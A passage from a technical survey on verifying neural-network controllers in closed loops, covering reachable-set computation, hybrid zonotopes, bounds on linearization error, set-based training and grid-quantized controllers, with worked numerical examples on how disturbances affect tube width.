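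They then chain k copies of this network and search for the farthest state in each chosen direction. The search splits the initial box into cells, computes upper and lower bounds for each, and discards those that cannot contain the maximum. It stops when the bounds are close enough. Because it splits only where the maximum might be, it can need far fewer cells than a uniform grid. The directions also change at each step to match the shape of the reachable set, which reduces the overestimate that a fixed shape would cause.

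Entesari and Fazlyab allow only a known constant term in the plant equation. With an unknown disturbance, each w(j) would become another input to the chained network. For a loop with two state variables and two disturbance components, the search after 20 steps would cover a box with 42 dimensions instead of two. Splitting every dimension once would produce over four trillion cells. A practical search would have to leave most of the disturbances unsplit, which would give looser bounds on their effects.

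### Exact sets when few neurons switch

Hybrid zonotopes avoid the relaxation error by representing each piece of a ReLU network's output exactly. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* applies them to loops in which both the plant model and the controller are recurrent networks, which carry internal memory from one step to the next. The set has to preserve the relation between the current state and this memory, so the method tracks pairs of internal values that come from the same initial state.

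Each unstable neuron adds four ordinary generators, one yes-or-no factor and three equations to the description. In an experiment with two carts connected by springs and dampers, there were 3, 5, 6 and 9 unstable neurons at steps 2, 3, 4 and 5. Nine yes-or-no factors allow up to 2⁹ = 512 combinations, although many may be impossible.

To stay within its limit on yes-or-no factors, the method ranks all unstable neurons by the area of their triangular relaxation, which is −lu/2 for an input range [l, u]. It represents the neurons with the largest areas exactly and relaxes the rest. With a limit of two in the cart experiment, step 5 needs two yes-or-no factors instead of nine, but it also needs seven more ordinary generators. Raising the limit never makes the set larger, and the set is exact once the limit covers every unstable neuron.

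The experiment has no disturbance. A disturbance would be easy to add as ordinary generators, but it could make more neurons unstable. Suppose the controller in the running example had one extra neuron that switched at x₁ = 0.13 and barely affected the motion. Over 20 steps, the true set would cross this kink

- never, with ε = 0,
- at three steps, with ε = 0.01, and
- at 19 steps, with ε = 0.05.

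In the last case, one neuron can produce up to 2¹⁹ combinations, over half a million. The set could remain exact, but the tool might run out of time or memory, or have to relax most of these choices.

Reducing the number of unstable neurons does not always shorten the runtime much. In tests with OvertPoly on TORA, using CROWN to compute tighter ranges cut the number from 126 to 53 but the runtime by only 13%. The final set stayed the same because the encoding was exact in both cases.

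### Bounding linearization error together with disturbances

Linearizing a nonlinear plant creates an error that depends on the width of the reachable set, and the disturbance makes the set wider. An error bound computed in advance for a fixed region can therefore be too loose, or invalid if the set leaves that region.

At each step, Fang and colleagues' method encloses the linearization error in a box and adds that box to the disturbance set. The box does not have to be centred on zero, so it can be narrower when the error lies mostly on one side.

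The size of the error and the width of the tube depend on each other, so the method alternates between planning a trajectory, choosing a feedback controller and recomputing the tube. A solution that satisfies all the conditions at once guarantees that the tube contains every disturbed run.

The error bound comes from the plant's second derivatives. Standard interval methods bound each derivative over the whole box around the planned state. Fang and colleagues instead change the planned state into the actual one, one coordinate at a time. In the early steps, most coordinates still have their planned values, so the derivatives vary less.

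For the function x₁²x₂ on the box [−r, r]², linearized at the origin, the true error is at most r³. The standard method bounds it by 3r³, and the path-based method by 2r³. The path-based bound is never looser than the standard one when the box is centred on the planned state. Computing it took 0.36 milliseconds on a satellite model and 0.94 milliseconds on a quadrotor, about twice as long as computing the standard bound in the same software.

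The optimizer can also move the planned trajectory to where the plant is closer to linear. In a separate test, shifting randomly chosen planned states within a small neighbourhood narrowed the error bound by 16% for the satellite and 29% for the quadrotor.

This approach builds a fresh disturbance at every step into the problem, but its list of generators grows with the horizon. For n state variables, each step adds n generators for the disturbance and n for the linearization error. The method also stores how every earlier step affects every later one, so the number of matrices grows with the square of the horizon. A graphics processor makes this manageable for problems with up to 168 state variables, and the fastest cases reach 67 updates a second.

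As with relaxation error, the method treats the linearization error as an independent disturbance, although this error depends on the state. The method also designs its own feedback controller, so its tight tubes do not show that it could verify a given neural controller.

### Changing the controller

All the methods so far except the last, which designs new feedback, keep the network fixed. Training a network that is easier to analyze can reduce both the true width and the excess.

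The navigation benchmark in the 2026 competition has two controllers for the same task, one with standard training and one with set-based training, which passes sets of states through the network and penalizes large output sets. CORA had to split the initial set for the standard controller and took 412 seconds on it, compared with 2.3 seconds on the set-trained controller. JuliaReach verified only the set-trained controller.

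CORA verified both controllers, so the standard one was safe too, and JuliaReach failed to verify it because it overestimated the reachable set by too much. The comparison does not show whether set-based training also made the true reachable set smaller. The benchmark has no disturbance, so it does not test how well either controller would resist one.

Retraining can have a large effect even without a special method. *Polyhedral Enclosures* reports results for new networks with the same layer sizes as the competition's, trained to imitate an optimization-based controller. On TORA, the volume of the computed set fell from 0.67 to 0.0019, and OvertPoly's runtime fell from 562 seconds to 2. On Unicycle, the runtime also fell, from 3,941 to 1,165 seconds, but the reported volume rose from 0.000016 to 36. The target region has a volume of 0.035, so if 36 is the volume of the final set, that set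 cannot fit inside the target.

**One action per box.** Tian and colleagues change the network so that a tool does not need to relax it at all. They add a fixed input layer that divides the state space into a grid of boxes. The rest of the network receives only the boundaries of the current box, so every state in the box gets the same action. Standard algorithms can still train the rest of the network.

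The analysis tool, BBReach, finds the grid boxes that overlap the current set, uses the network to compute the action for each box, and encloses the plant's motion under those fixed actions. It needs no information about the network's layers, size or activation functions. It merges neighbouring sets to keep their number manageable. Tian and colleagues report that the new networks achieve rewards comparable to those of ordinary ones, and that BBReach is faster and gives tighter sets than tools that relax the network.

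The change moves some of the error from the analysis into the real system. Suppose the controller u = −0.5x in the earlier plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k) receives only the centre of a grid cell of width d. Its action can then be wrong by up to 0.5 × d/2 = d/4, which acts like an extra disturbance. With ε = 0.01 and d = 0.02, the guaranteed limit on the half-width rises from 0.033 to 0.050. A finer grid reduces this error but requires more network queries.

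Disturbances increase the number of those queries, because a wider set overlaps more cells. If the set spans three cells in each direction, a system with two state variables needs nine queries per step, and one with 12 needs 531,441. Splitting has the same difficulty in high dimensions, but here the difficulty can recur at every step.

**A weaker controller can slow the growth of the computed set while enlarging the true one.** Set-based training, or a limit on how quickly the controller's output changes, may make the controller react less strongly to the state. In the same plant, suppose training weakens the controller from u = −0.5x to u = −0.3x. If a tool bounds the plant and controller separately, its multiplier falls from 1.7 to 1.5, so the computed set grows more slowly. But the true multiplier rises from 0.7 to 0.9, so the true half-width levels off at 10ε instead of 3.3ε.

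The toy model of runaway growth has a similar trade-off. If training halves the relaxation error but weakens the contraction from a = 0.8 to a = 0.9, the largest disturbance the analysis can handle falls from 0.01 to 0.005. A network that is easier to bound can therefore make the loop harder to verify once there is a disturbance.

**Lowering the true width.** Changing the controller can also remove the real violation in the running example with ε = 0.05. The loop currently shrinks the state by 10% at each turn. If a new controller shrank it by 12%, the true half-width would level off at 0.497, just inside the limit of 0.5, and the loop would be safe forever.

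A tool that computes a new box at every step would still report a violation at step 4, because 0.88√2 is about 1.24, which is greater than 1, so the boxes keep growing. Verifying this loop requires both a better controller and a better set computation. No controller can bring the half-width below ε, which is 0.05 here.
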